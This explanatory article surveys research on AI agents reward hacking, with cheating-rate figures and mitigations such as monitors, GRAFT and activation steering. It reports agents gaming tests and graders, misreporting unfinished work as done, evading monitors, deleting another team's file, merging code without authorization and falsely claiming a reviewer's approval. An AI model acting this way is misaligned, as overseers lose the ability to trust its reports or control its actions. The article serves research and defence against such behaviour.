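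Agents cheat on realistic tasks as well as on tasks designed to tempt them. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses coding tasks with contradictory requirements, which a model can pass only by cheating. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that models also exploit the grading system on difficult but solvable tasks that ask them to make real code run faster. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or working out the answer from nearby metadata. The lowest exploit rate was 0 percent, for a Claude model. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of the dangers of AI, reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that in 72 percent of the hacking episodes in Thaman's study, the model gave an explicit rationale in its reasoning, often presenting the exploit as legitimate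 problem-solving. MIRI also finds that exploits have come to involve more steps.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, measured how much looking up answers inflates scores on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems. In 63 percent of its successful runs, Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor hid the record of past code changes and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. Opus had retrieved fixes for about 55 percent of all the problems but lost only 14 points, so it could apparently have solved most of those problems without looking up the fix. Some of the drop may also come from losing legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation.

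Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating overall but does not eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, each under three prompts. Without any instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time but solved the task honestly only 26.1 percent of the time. Under the strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. For four models, a prompt against cheating increased it. Cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test infrastructure, much as a policy trained with a length penalty may shift to another shortcut.

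### How common cheating is in late 2026

On December 1, 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the benchmark covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Its broad definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free space in a shared store of build files, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

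The table gives the share of runs with cheating for eight of the 20 models. The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
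| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from the same period differ so much in how often they cheat that cheating can't be an unavoidable result of training on checkable rewards. The rates also depend heavily on the task. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Cheating seems less common in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2 percent and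 severe cases of evading monitors in roughly another 2 percent. Some agents merged code without authorization or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it.

Højmark and colleagues found that versions of o3 had learned to work out what graders reward. A model that has learned this may cheat less when it expects a test, so a low cheating rate on a benchmark is weaker evidence that it rarely cheats elsewhere.

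### Penalizing the cheats that a monitor catches

A developer could have a monitor read each training run and take away the reward when it finds cheating. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) evaluates language-model judges on Terminal-Wrench, a collection of agent runs. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest runs, the judges caught 62 percent of the hacks when they could read the agent's reasoning and 44 percent when they saw only its actions. The agents had been told to hack, and a language model then removed the references to this instruction, so the figures for spontaneous cheating may differ.

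If 2 percent of 10,000 training runs were cheats, such a monitor would catch 124 of the 200 cheats and also flag 490 honest runs. Four out of five penalties would fall on honest work. The 76 missed cheats would keep their full reward, so training would favour the kinds of cheating that the monitor can't detect.

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues proposed a way around this, called GRAFT, on Anthropic's alignment blog. The training program lets a flagged run change only a separate set of parameters, rather than penalizing it, and the developer deletes those parameters at the end. Deleting them also prevented hacks that the monitors could not detect. This may be because the separate parameters learn cheating in general, which leaves little pressure on the rest of the model to learn it too. So far the experiments cover only small models and simple monitors.

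Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, leave the reward alone and intervene while the finished model works. They compare the model's internal activity in passages where it hacks with passages where it declines to, which gives a direction v associated with hacking. As the model reasons, a program measures how far its activity h extends along v. If this amount p exceeds a threshold τ, the program removes the excess:

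h ← h − max(0, p − τ) · v

Below the threshold nothing changes, so most of the model's reasoning stays as it was. The researchers report that this substantially reduced hacking by Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, with little loss of ability, and that directions found in coding tasks also worked outside coding. But a developer who trained the model against this measurement might teach it to hide its hacking from the measurement too.

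### Work that only looks finished

Outright cheating may be easier to fix than the related habit of making work look better than it is. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that models' ability to make their work seem good was improving faster than the work itself. The post draws mostly on its author's use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly skipped parts and then said it had finished, often with a long list of what it had done. The skipped parts tended to be difficult and hard to check. When asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, the model usually admitted at once that it hadn't.

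The author suspects that the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training is the cause. If a grader notices a failed attempt more readily than a missing one, a model earns more reward by leaving out the hard part without mentioning it than by trying and failing. Rubrics are a common way to grade such tasks, so they could reward the same behavior. This fits the post's observations that runs in which a model cheated and overstated its results could look better to an AI reviewer than runs that achieved more, and that reviewers missed much more cheating when their instructions didn't name the kind to look for. A rubric for a long task should therefore include an item for each part of the work, and one that penalizes claiming to have done a part that is missing.

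*Why do models task game* offers some indirect support. Across many models, the ones that cheated more on agent tasks also more often invented plausible answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that doesn't exist. The post treats this as weak evidence of a general tendency to bluff, since developers' priorities could explain both.

Newer models seem better. The Redwood post found Opus 4.6 significantly better than 4.5 at finishing its work, though the problem remained. It gave a 70 percent chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks of comparable difficulty, and about a 45 percent chance that it would almost disappear. Eight months later, Gray Swan found low rates for the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models, which is consistent with the more hopeful side of that forecast. These results don't settle it, because the post predicts that the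 habit will persist where even experts disagree about what good work is, and a benchmark that counts cheating on ordinary tasks doesn't cover such work. The author also made unusually heavy demands on the models, often leaving them to work alone for long periods, so ordinary users probably saw less of the problem.

### Choosing and combining the scorers

A check is the best choice when it covers most of what matters, as with the final answer to a calculation, and the policy already solves a fair share of the tasks without exploiting flaws in the check. For agents, the developer should keep the tests where the agent can't edit them, hold some back, and remove any copy of the answer that the agent could find.

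Rubrics suit questions like the one about warfarin, where an expert can say what the answer must contain but no program can test it. The expert should review the rubric alongside the highest-scoring answers from the current policy, because a missing item is easier to notice when an answer exploits the omission. A learned reward is still useful for qualities that people recognise but struggle to define, such as whether a story is funny or a letter of condolence sounds sincere.

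Most assistants need a mixture of checks and written criteria, and it matters how the scores are combined. If passing the test suite and getting a perfect rubric score each add 0.5 to the reward, code that fails its tests but meets every written criterion scores the same as working code that meets none. Multiplying the two scores instead gives code that fails its tests zero, whatever its rubric score. On very hard tasks, though, almost every attempt would then get zero, and cheating may be the only behaviour that training reinforces, so partial credit for each test passed is safer there.

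A learned score needs a limit before it is added to the other scores, because a single overrated response could otherwise outweigh every check. The developer can pass it through the sigmoid function, which keeps it between 0 and 1, and give it a small weight. In the warfarin example, the advice to stop the ibuprofen is worth a third of the rubric. If the whole rubric counts for 1 and the learned score for tone has a weight of 0.1, a response that leaves out that advice loses a third of a point and can gain at most 0.1 for its tone.
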